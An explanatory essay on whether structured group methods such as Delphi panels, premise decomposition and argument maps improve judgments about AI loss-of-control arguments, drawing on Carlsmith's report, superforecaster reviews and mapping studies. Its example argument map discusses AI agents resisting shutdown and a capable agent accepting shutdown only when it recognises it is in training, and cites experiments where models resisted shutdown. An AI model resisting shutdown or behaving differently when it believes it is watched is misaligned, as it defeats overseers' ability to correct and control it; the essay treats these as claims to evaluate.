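# Do structured group deliberation methods improve judgments about speculative AI risk arguments?

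## What structured deliberation is and what it is supposed to improve

Structured group deliberation is any procedure that fixes in advance how group members give estimates, exchange reasons and revise their views. An ordinary committee has no such rules and talks until it more or less agrees. Researchers began to develop these procedures in the 1950s, mainly for forecasts and for policy questions that lacked good data. In recent years, researchers have also applied them to the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe.

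It is unclear whether structured deliberation improves judgments about speculative arguments about AI risk. Most experiments on group judgment used questions whose answers the experimenters already knew, often population figures or similar facts, but an argument about AI catastrophe may stay unsettled for decades.

### A group asked about loss of control

Suppose a government ministry brings twelve people together and asks them how likely advanced AI is to escape human control. Some build AI systems, others are economists or forecasters, and one is a senior official.

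Two members of the ministry's group who both answer "5%" may be judging different outcomes, because sources define the risk differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". If people could stop the systems only by switching off most of the world's data centres, the first definition would apply and the second arguably would not. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered a narrower outcome, in which AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended permanently disempower more or less all of humanity by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks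 from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Unlike Carlsmith's definition, the survey's would exclude a world run by machines in which nobody dies and include an AI error in a nuclear warning system that killed a billion people.

The argument also has several steps, each of them uncertain. Carlsmith set out six:

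1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand what power is good for.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe versions that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power on a scale that does more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity.
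6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each step gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps hold, and these probabilities are multiplied to give the overall estimate. Modest disagreements about each step therefore compound. Someone who gives every step 90% ends at 53%, while someone who gives every step 70% ends at 12%. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, which he called "highly-unstable", and a year later it had risen above 10%.

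There is no close precedent to check such numbers against. People who worry about AI often compare humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith called that comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled their fate, and they had no hand in designing humans, whereas humans will shape the systems they build. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, pointed out that nobody can learn about a novel risk by trial and error. Price did not think this made estimates worthless, since risk managers often have to extract rough probabilities from expert opinion. Price's example was the Space Shuttle. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put the rate at about 1 in 100. The shuttle is a limited comparison, however, because the engineers who warned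 against the fatal 1986 launch of *Challenger* had, as Price acknowledged, designed the part they were worried about, and nobody has yet designed the AI systems that the ministry is asking about.

Finally, the group may wait a long time to learn whether it was right. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many readers could expect to live to see the answer, and the 2026 survey included questions about dates as late as 2100. A good record on questions that resolve sooner is not yet a useful substitute, because so far it has not identified the people with the best long-run judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed a 2022 tournament in which 169 people, some experts and some superforecasters (generalists with a record of top accuracy in past tournaments), forecast threats to humanity. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes.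 The correlation between accuracy on those 38 and beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) divided the material that goes into decisions into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it; speculation, which has little or none; and opinion, the broad area in between. The report's experiments dealt with opinion. Dalkey thought some of the results would also apply to speculation, but doubted that a decision-maker would have much use for a refined version of it. The loss-of-control argument falls into more than one of these categories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists experiments on shutdown resistance and autonomous replication, and classes them as evidence about component capabilities, not about full loss of control. So the group has some evidence for the early steps of the argument and much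 less for the later ones.

### Three methods

In **argument mapping**, the group draws a diagram of a conclusion, the premises that support it and the objections to each premise. For the ministry's question, "AI will escape human control" would go at the top, with claims about capability, motive and opportunity beneath it. Members can then see which premise they are arguing about.

In a **Delphi panel**, members answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and often their reasons, and answer again. After two or more rounds, the organisers take the median or mean of the last answers as the group's view. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method.

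In **crowdsourced analysis**, a group works online to produce a shared written assessment, not just a number. The blog Eight to Late (2020) describes SWARM, a platform built for a US intelligence research programme, where members post evidence and draft reports, then comment on and rate one another's work. The top-rated draft becomes the group's report.

### Four things a method might improve

People who recommend these methods tend to say they lead to "better judgment". The phrase can mean at least four things, and a group can gain one without the others.

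*Accuracy* is how close a judgment comes to what turns out to be true. For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, after Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then average over all the questions:

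Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

Because the errors are squared, a forecaster who overstates or understates their confidence gets a worse expected score. If a forecaster believes 0.8 and reports it, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 1.0 to sound decisive raises it to 0.20, and so does reporting 0.6.

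*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated person gives claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them come true. Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives the town no new information, and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says "90%" before every wet day and "10%" before every dry one. This forecaster is badly calibrated, because it rains on all of the 90% days, but has a better Brier score of 0.01.

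Both measures need many resolved questions, and for loss of control there is only one. If no catastrophe has happened by 2070, a member who said 5% scores 0.0025 and a member who said 10% scores 0.01. The scores differ by only 0.0075, although the second member thought a catastrophe was twice as likely, and both expected this outcome. If a catastrophe did happen, the forecasts would probably never be scored.

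*Quality of reasoning* is how well a judgment is supported, whether or not it turns out to be true. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* lists the US intelligence agencies' written standards for it, which include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainties, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternatives and arguing clearly. Such standards are attractive for AI risk because they can be applied today. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* took this approach and tested whether analysts wrote better-reasoned reports on a new platform than with their usual tools. But meeting these standards doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, and an unsupported guess can be right by luck.

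*Agreement* is the easiest of the four to see and probably the easiest to mistake for success. In one of the RAND experiments, two groups of five answered twenty factual questions, taking turns to discuss them face to face or answer anonymous questionnaires. The discussants reached a consensus on all but one question, but Dalkey found that the questionnaire group's median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the consensus was closer on only 7. The sample was too small for that difference to be statistically significant, but the discussants' near-unanimity did not make them more accurate. For the ministry, a panel that ends with half its members at 1% and half at 30% may be more useful than one that settles on 10%, if the members can explain why they differ.

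### What a method has to beat

Researchers can only show experimentally that a method works by comparing it with something else. They use three baselines: one person working alone, a *statistical group* (people who never interact and whose estimates are averaged), and an unstructured meeting.

Outperforming a lone person is little evidence that structured deliberation helps, because simply averaging people's guesses does that too. If the true answer is 50 and five people guess 20, 30, 60, 70 and 90 without talking to each other, their guesses are off by 24 on average. The mean of their guesses is 54, which is off by only 4 because the high and low guesses largely cancel out. The median, 60, is off by 10. Dalkey gave a general reason why the median does well. Everyone on the opposite side of the median from the truth is at least as far from the truth as the median is, so the median is never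 worse than half the group. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation.

Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. In the same tournament, superforecasters and experts both underestimated the progress that AI would make on four benchmarks, giving it average probabilities of 9.7% and 24.6% respectively. If deliberation is worthwhile, it should help with such errors by bringing out a reason that changes the whole group's view.

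Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, show how much the choice of baseline matters. They assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, eleven for each method, and had them estimate ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000. In a nominal group, members write down an estimate, talk, and then write down another in private. In a prediction market, participants buy and sell contracts whose final value depends on the right answer.

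| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Beat members' own first estimates? | Significantly beat the statistical group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | 5.62 | Yes | Yes |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | Yes | No |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | Yes | No |
| Unstructured meeting | 7.21 | No first estimates taken | No first estimates taken |

All three structured methods look better than individuals, but only Delphi looks better than the statistical group, and by a modest margin. The differences among the four methods were not statistically significant. Impressions were also a poor guide to accuracy, since the students rated the Delphi panels worst for disagreement even though those panels made the smallest errors.

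These figures can't safely be applied to the ministry's group. The students had no bosses in the room and mostly knew the same things, so meetings had little chance to go wrong and exchanging information could add little. Graefe and Armstrong expected structure to matter more when group members know different things and pressure is high. A panel on AI risk fits that description fairly well, but their experiment did not test this conjecture.

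### What goes wrong in ordinary meetings

Structured methods exist largely because unstructured discussion has known faults. The best known is deference to status. People of lower rank keep their doubts to themselves or are overruled when they voice them. Price recounted that on the day before the launch of *Challenger*, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals on the booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. Their managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. Then NASA officials on the conference call said they were "appalled", and the managers overruled the engineers. One disaster cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a group can have the right information and still make the wrong decision. Talkativeness can have the same effect as rank. Dalkey noted that whoever talks most sways the group, though how much people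 talk has very little to do with how much they know.

A second fault is anchoring, in which people's estimates stay near the first number they hear. If the senior official opens the ministry's meeting with "surely no more than one per cent", a member who had privately thought 20% may say 5%. A published figure such as Carlsmith's could also serve as an anchor. Graefe and Armstrong's markets needed a starting price, which would have anchored the traders, so they included a reference figure in every question and kept it the same across all four methods.

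Groups also neglect facts that only one member knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" experiments, in which the facts everyone knows favour the worse of two options and the facts favouring the better one are each known only to individual members. Such groups typically choose the worse option. Selfish motives do not seem to explain this, since the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* gave members the same preferences and paid them for a good choice, and they still chose badly most of the time. Jarrett (2009), writing for the British Psychological Society, described a meta-analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups, which found that groups spend most of their time discussing information their members already share. It also found that groups do better on problems with a correct answer than when they are seeking a consensus opinion, which is discouraging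 for a panel on AI risk. In the ministry's group, everyone will have read the same two or three famous arguments. One engineer may know that a particular monitoring system fails under heavy load, but the discussion can easily end without anyone asking about it.

The three methods handle some of these problems better than others. Anonymity in a Delphi panel hides rank, and people who first make a private estimate do so before anyone else's estimate can anchor them. It is harder to make sure that the engineer's fact reaches the group. A Delphi questionnaire can ask for reasons and an argument map has a place for objections, but the engineer still has to realise that the others do not know about the fault and that it matters to the question.

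## Breaking an AI risk argument into claims a group can judge

Splitting an AI risk argument into narrow claims lets group members use what they know and helps the group see what it disagrees about. An engineer who knows that a monitoring system fails under heavy load can't do much with the question of whether AI will escape human control, because it is too broad for one fact to change the answer much. The engineer could say more about a narrower claim, such as that developers will notice a misbehaving system before it does serious damage. Splitting the argument can also change the group's final estimate a good deal, and people dispute whether the change is for the better.

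### From prose to premises

Suppose the ministry's group starts from this sentence: "Companies are racing to build AI agents they don't understand, and sooner or later one will get out of hand." Nobody can sensibly put a probability on that, because "sooner or later" has no date and "out of hand" could mean anything from a deleted database to human extinction. The sentence also combines several claims, including the unstated claim that nobody will stop the agent in time.

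One way to repair it is to work backwards. The group decides what outcome would count and by what date, then asks what would have to happen first. It writes each of those things down as a claim, with a threshold wherever the claim involves an amount, and adds the words "given that the earlier claims are true". Those words turn the estimate into a conditional probability. For three claims A, B and C:

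P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This rule holds however closely the claims are connected. People get wrong answers from it when they use their estimate of C on its own instead of their estimate of C given A and B.

Carlsmith's report shows how many terms need defining before a group can judge an argument's claims. His first premise is about "APS" systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware), which make plans and understand what power is good for. To count as advanced, they must outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. He set the threshold for harm at one trillion 2021 dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He left other phrases imprecise, including "strong incentives" and "much harder". He admitted that his premises were not precise enough for a prediction market, but warned that very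 precise wording can exclude scenarios that matter.

A group can also divide the same argument into different claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) makes separate claims that some capable systems with the wrong goals will seek power and that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith's fourth premise combines the power-seeking with the trillion dollars of damage. A group that has test results from current models may prefer the separate claims, because an experiment can show a model seeking power but can't show much about the damage. However the group divides the argument, it can also draw the claims as a diagram.

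### Carlsmith's numbers

Carlsmith's 2021 estimates for the six premises multiply out as follows.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running total | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems may do the same work |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
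| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents may come first and prompt a response |
| 5. This grows into permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | A trillion dollars of damage is far from total defeat |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | He had not thought about this one much |

Because the total is a product, changing the probability of one premise changes the total in the same proportion. If premise 3 goes from 40% to 80%, the total doubles to about 10%. If premise 6 goes from 95% to certainty, the total rises by only a quarter of a percentage point. A reader who treats the first two premises as certain and keeps the other four estimates gets 9.9%. The estimates for those two are probably the most out of date since 2021, so a group using the argument today should re-estimate them first.

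When Carlsmith used low and high guesses for all six premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. When he raised his overall estimate above 10% in May 2022, he added a note to the report but kept the six original numbers, so the report doesn't show which of them he would have changed.

### What superforecasters and reviewers made of the premises

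Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for superforecasters to review the report. Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, judged the premises independently. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and other superforecasters joined them. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's final forecasts.

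| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| The six numbers multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
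| Total the forecasters stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' total was lower than Carlsmith's, at 1% against 5%, but they were more worried than he was on the first three premises. Their final numbers for those premises multiply to 42%, against his 21%. For the last three, their numbers multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. Premise 5 accounts for the largest part of that gap, since his figure is eight times theirs. Further discussion between them should probably focus on whether the world could recover from a trillion-dollar AI failure.

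Groups should probably not spend their time on premise 6, which holds that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considered this largely an ethical question, which made him less inclined to defer to the superforecasters. He had a point, because a good record of forecasting elections and wars is little evidence of good judgment about whether a future run by machines would be worth having. A group can avoid the problem by forecasting whether disempowerment will happen and separately discussing how good or bad it would be.

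The exercise doesn't show whether discussion improved the estimates. The group's membership changed between the rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT during the eight months in between, and nobody knows the right answer. The exercise did expose problems with definitions. One forecaster gave two sets of numbers for two readings of "strategic awareness". The group also put 80% on APS systems being feasible by 2070 but only 40% on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, existing by then. Those answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference justified so large a gap. The superforecasters put 6% on out-of-control AGI causing an existential catastrophe by 2200, conditional on AGI arriving by 2070.

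Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their judgment on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.

Open Philanthropy had also collected reviews from twelve other readers. The form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, noted that some claims were imprecise but asked for rough probabilities because even those are better than words like "plausible". The reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with six at 2% or below and three at 30% or above. Collecting only these totals would have hidden the disagreement between two reviewers who both ended at 2% but agreed on very little else. One gave 10% to premise 1 and 95% to premise 4, while the other gave 90% to premise 1 and 10% to premise 4.

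The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, with probabilities of 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5. His paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges mathematical results that others had used to argue that AI systems with a wide variety of goals will seek power. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the highest total, and disputed both Carlsmith's numbers and how he reached them.

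### How a long chain can push the total too low

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% estimate came largely from the six-step format. People who want to look reasonable avoid extreme numbers, so their estimates drift towards 50%. Six steps at 50% each multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%, so halving the number of steps makes the same person's final estimate eight times higher.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, named this the "multiple stage fallacy". Harms, another MIRI researcher, quoted Yudkowsky's account while criticising a five-stage estimate of 2.6% by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Besides giving middling probabilities, people don't update enough on the earlier steps, and they forget that the outcome could happen in other ways.

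Failing to update can make the combined probability far too low. Suppose an argument has three steps, and each has a 90% chance if AI systems are hard to control and a 10% chance if they are easy to control. A group that thinks both cases equally likely will put each step at 50% when it considers that step alone, and multiplying gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, systems are probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance. If both happen, the third has an 89% chance. The correct total is 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36%. MIRI's favourite real example is Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's first run for the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages at which Trump might fail, but a candidate who survives the first three is probably stronger than Silver had assumed, and so more likely to survive the rest.

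Carlsmith accepted that other routes exist and called his estimate a lower bound. Someone might build these systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one that didn't look attractive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Harms named further routes outside Carlsmith's argument, including people using an obedient system to build a biological weapon, and humans gradually giving up power to stay competitive.

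The bias works against whichever side needs every step in the chain to hold. Harms illustrated this with an example in which humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. If a forecaster gives each year a seemingly safe 99% chance of survival, the chance of catastrophe over the whole century is 63%.

It is hard to tell to what extent the superforecasters made this mistake. Good Judgment asked them whether multiplying gave a different total from the one they would have stated directly. For most of the 21, the stated total matches the product of their six answers, so they may have just multiplied. But one forecaster stated a total of 15% when their answers multiply to 0.4%, and another stated 5% when theirs multiply to less than 0.01%. Either these two had other routes to the outcome in mind or they did not believe their own answers.

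Multiplying medians is unreliable, so the group's final figures, 0.2% by multiplying and 1% stated, are weaker support for Soares than they look. Suppose three people give two steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. The median for each step is 50%, so the medians multiply to 25%, but the median of the three people's own totals is 9%. In the first round, the superforecasters' medians multiplied to *more* than their median total.

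There are several things a group can do about long chains:

- Before estimating a step, members picture the world in which the earlier steps have already happened. For premise 5, that means a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and whatever people did to prevent it has failed.
- If several steps depend on one cause, such as how hard AI systems are to control, the group makes that cause a premise of its own.
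- The group adds a line for all other routes to the outcome.
- Members also state a total directly and explain any large gap between it and their product.

Soares also wanted a chain of premises for the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith had tried rewording his premises positively (e.g. "it won't be possible to build APS systems"), but survival then needs only one of the statements to be true, so the rewording does not test for the bias. A real survival chain might require developers to find a way to control advanced systems, every major developer to use it, and nobody to steal an unsafe system. At 60% each, the chance of survival is 22%, which contradicts a 5% chance of catastrophe. The group then has to find out which estimates are wrong, or which of the "requirements" humanity could do without. Carlsmith replied to Soares that people might well survive even if some item on such a list failed.

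He also tried a shorter argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This match is weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be, because he already had the six-premise answer and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

### How a detailed story can push it too high

Bentham's Bulldog agreed that people make this mistake but said they also make the opposite one, the *conjunction fallacy*, in which they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. "An AI system copies itself to servers abroad, hires people to run a laboratory and releases a virus that causes a pandemic" cannot be more likely than "an AI system causes a pandemic", since every case of the first is also a case of the second. Yet the longer version may feel more likely, because a listener can picture how each event leads to the next. Sceptics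 who distrust AI risk arguments with many steps often have this fallacy in mind.

Carlsmith had a related worry about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways nobody had discussed. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly already worried about it.

Breaking the story into a chain of claims helps correct this error, because each added detail has a probability below 100% and so lowers the probability of the whole story. A group can also first estimate the probability of the outcome alone, then check that no detailed version gets a higher number. Someone can write an equally detailed story in which things go well, to see whether it feels just as convincing. The group can also ask how often past predictions of the same general type came true, although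 for AI people will disagree about which predictions belong to that type.

The two sets of remedies conflict. Worry about long chains is a reason to merge steps, but as Carlsmith pointed out, an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. He and Soares partly agreed. Carlsmith thought a good argument should have as many steps as the subject has and should show how they are connected. Soares thought that after a few improbable steps the later ones should become nearly certain, so further splitting would hardly lower the total probability. A workable compromise is to split a premise when members disagree about its parts or have separate evidence on them, and to stop when the next part would get close to 100% anyway. Soares and Harms argued from examples, not experiments, so a group has little evidence on whether splitting too much or too little causes the larger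 error.

### Experiments on splitting an estimate

Researchers have experimentally tested splitting a different kind of question, such as how many steps the staircase inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk has. A group can compare guesses and settle on a number in the middle. Or it can reason that the monument is about 70 metres tall, like a building of 20 floors, and that each floor needs 10 to 15 steps, which gives 200 to 300 steps. The true number is 206. This second approach is called a Fermi estimate.

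*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) studied both approaches in online chatrooms in Argentina. In the first experiment, 125 groups of four discussed general-knowledge questions without advice on method, and trained raters scored the conversations. Groups that did more splitting made smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). These groups had not started with better individual guesses than the others.

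A second experiment tested whether splitting the problem into smaller estimates caused the improvement. Before their discussion, 60 groups of four each watched a short video. Half the groups were told to split the problem, and the other half were told to share their first guesses and combine them however they liked. The groups told to split the problem made errors that were 0.26 standard deviations smaller (Cohen's *d*), a small effect that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Their answers were better than 73% of their members' first guesses, compared with 63% in the other groups.

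In the third experiment, everyone had to split the question into parts, but 80 people did it in groups of four and 80 did it alone, typing out their reasoning. Those who worked in groups made smaller errors, again by 0.26 standard deviations. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues concluded that averaging the answers of people who worked alone would not match group discussion. However, the results they report for this experiment compare the errors of individuals, not of averages. Averaging alone removes a lot of error, so averaging the answers of people who worked alone might have closed some or all of the gap.

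Groups probably did better because members corrected one another's estimates of the components. Phrases such as "too much" or "better" came up far more often in groups than in solitary reasoning, and people who used them more made smaller errors afterwards. This is encouraging for the ministry and suggests that members should discuss the premises together instead of each filling in a form. But Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues said that their findings apply to a fairly narrow class of estimation problems, and that it is not yet known whether splitting a question helps with judgments that have no numerical answer.

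An argument about AI is harder to split into parts than an estimate of the steps in a staircase, for three reasons. First, Carlsmith's chain covers only one of several routes to catastrophe, whereas multiplying the number of floors by the steps per floor can't leave anything out. Second, errors in a Fermi estimate have a fair chance of cancelling, because someone who guesses too many floors may guess too few steps for each. With probabilities, a habit of avoiding high numbers lowers the estimate for every premise, and the errors accumulate. Third, premise 5 makes sense only to someone who has first imagined premises 1 to 4 coming true, while estimating the steps on a floor doesn't require imagining a strange world.

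The components of the staircase are also familiar. When a member of one group suggested ten steps per floor, another could answer that fifteen was closer, because both had climbed plenty of stairs. The ministry's engineer can similarly correct the others about monitoring systems. Nobody in the room can do this for premise 5, because none of them has seen the world respond to a trillion-dollar AI failure.

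## Argument maps: how to draw one and whether it improves judgment

Unlike a list of premises with a probability beside each, an argument map has room for objections and for a second argument that leads to the same conclusion. Students who spend a semester drawing maps get noticeably better at analysing arguments, though it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the maps. Hardly anyone has tested whether a map makes a group's probability estimates more accurate.

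### Drawing a map

Suppose the ministry's engineer says: "A capable AI agent would obviously resist shutdown. It will try to finish its task, and it can't do that once someone turns it off. Besides, we've already seen models do this in experiments." A second member objects that developers could train the agent to accept shutdown, and a third replies. The group could map the exchange like this, with square brackets around the claims that nobody said aloud:

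- C. A capable AI agent would resist shutdown.
  - Because
    - 1a. A capable AI agent would try to finish its task.
    - 1b. Shutdown would stop it from finishing.
    - 1c. [An agent that is trying to finish a task would usually resist whatever would stop it.]
      - However
        - 2a. Developers can train an agent to accept shutdown.
        - 2b. [An agent that accepts shutdown in training will also accept it in use.]
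          - However
            - 3a. A capable agent may recognise that it is in training and accept shutdown only then.
  - Because
    - 4a. Some current AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments.
    - 4b. [A capable AI agent would behave like those models.]

The group starts with the conclusion, written as a full sentence that someone could deny. It then decides which supporting claims belong together. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy treats a reason as a set of claims that work together, not as a single claim. Claim 1a supports the conclusion only if 1b is also true, so both go under the same "because". Claims 4a and 4b would still support the conclusion if everything in the first branch were false, so they go in a separate branch.

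Confusing the two arrangements was the most common mistake Twardy saw among students, including very bright ones. This matters for a group estimating probabilities because claims under one "because" work like Carlsmith's premises. If any of them fails, the reason gives no support. If the group drew 1a and 1b as separate reasons, the argument would appear to hold even if one of them failed.

The next step is to add the unstated assumptions. Twardy's students looked for them with Neil Thomason's Rabbit Rule, which requires every meaningful word in the conclusion to appear somewhere in each reason. The word "resist" is in neither 1a nor 1b, so the engineer must be assuming something about when agents resist, and 1c states that assumption. People tend to word these missing premises too strongly. "An agent always resists whatever would stop it" would complete the argument equally well, but it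 is easy to refute and the engineer probably doesn't believe it.

A companion rule requires each important word in a premise to appear in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. Anyone can apply both rules by circling matching words, but this won't reveal when a word is used with two meanings. Twardy's example is an argument that a crust of bread is better than a steak, because a crust is better than nothing and nothing is better than a steak. In arguments about AI, "goal" can cause the same problem, because it may mean the task a user typed in or an aim the system pursues in every situation.

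An objection goes under the premise it challenges. The member who says that developers can train agents to accept shutdown disputes only 1c. That objection has an unstated premise, 2b, and the reply goes under it. The group can now see that this branch depends on whether agents' behaviour in training carries over to use. That question is much narrower than the one the group started with, and researchers can partly test it.

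A map's arrows stand for evidence, but people can easily put an explanation where evidence should go. Twardy's students mapped a chapter that used an experiment to support a theory about inconsistent behaviour, and most drew the theory as a reason to believe the experiment's results. A panel would make the same mistake if it wrote "AI models want to survive" under 4a. The experimental records are the evidence for 4a, and a wish to survive is one possible explanation of those records.

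Drawing a map takes time. Twardy estimated half an hour or more for a two-paragraph argument, and he needed over an hour for a passage of Hume that he already knew well. A language model can produce a first draft. *Graphionale* (2026), a study of how diagrams of AI-written reasoning affect people's decisions, prompts a model to list an author's claims, shorten them, add any implied premises that the logic needs and link them with arrows. The prompt allows arrows only for support, so a panel using it would have to add the objections itself.

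Two careful people can also draw different maps of the same text. When Twardy's students mapped a short letter to a newspaper, they disagreed even about its conclusion. The letter mocked the idea that Shakespeare was Italian by asking whether Isaac Asimov, whose novels are mostly set in space, was a Martian. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) mapped a dispute among experts. Its analysts expected such differences, so they each worked through the first paper alone before comparing results. Two members of a panel could do the same. The analysts also kept mapping separate from judging how strong the arguments were, which is sensible because a branch with many boxes can look stronger than it is.

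### What the teaching studies found

Most studies of argument mapping have tested students at the start and end of a semester, often with the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. To compare results across tests, researchers divide the average gain by the standard deviation of the scores, so a gain of 0.5 is half a standard deviation.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder developed an intensive mapping course at the University of Melbourne, wrote its materials and for some years was its only teacher. Twardy came from a rival department at Monash University that doubted the results, and he suspected that van Gelder's enthusiasm explained most of them. So he took over the lectures for a class of about 135, despite having little teaching experience. By his account the first half of the course went badly, yet the students gained almost as much as earlier classes had. This is decent evidence that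 the method does not depend on van Gelder giving the lectures, although he still taught two of the nine discussion groups.

Álvarez Ortiz's master's thesis at Melbourne, *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?* (2007), combined 119 results from 52 studies, ten of them from courses that used mapping. Van Gelder's *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015) pooled 26 studies of mapping courses. For comparison, van Gelder cited a 2008 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, which covered 117 studies of critical thinking teaching in general.

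*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) added a control group and a better test. At Princeton University, 105 first-year students took a twelve-week seminar in which they mapped published philosophy papers, and another 56 did not take the seminar. Both groups took the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, before and after the seminar.

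| Source | Gain with mapping (standard deviations) | Gain without mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Twardy | 0.72 | About 0.3, typical of other courses |
| Álvarez Ortiz | 0.68, or 0.78 with a lot of practice | 0.34 in philosophy departments' other critical thinking courses; 0.12 from ordinary university study |
| van Gelder | About 0.7, or 0.85 in the most intensive courses | 0.34 from critical thinking teaching in general; 0.11 from a semester at university |
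| Cullen and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.11 in the control group |

The rows of the table are not independent, although together they seem to show that mapping doubles the gain from a critical thinking course. Van Gelder's pool includes Twardy's class. Van Gelder also supervised Álvarez Ortiz's thesis, and his team had already collected much of the data for it. Cullen and colleagues helped create the free mapping software that they recommend to other teachers. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, but people with a stake in mapping produced nearly all of them.

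None of these studies assigned students to mapping at random. Van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing a mapping course with a similar course without mapping. The classes compared also differed in their teachers, students and hours of homework. Cullen and colleagues could not randomise either, but they recruited controls mainly from students who had been interested in the seminar and had not got a place, which should make the two groups similar in motivation.

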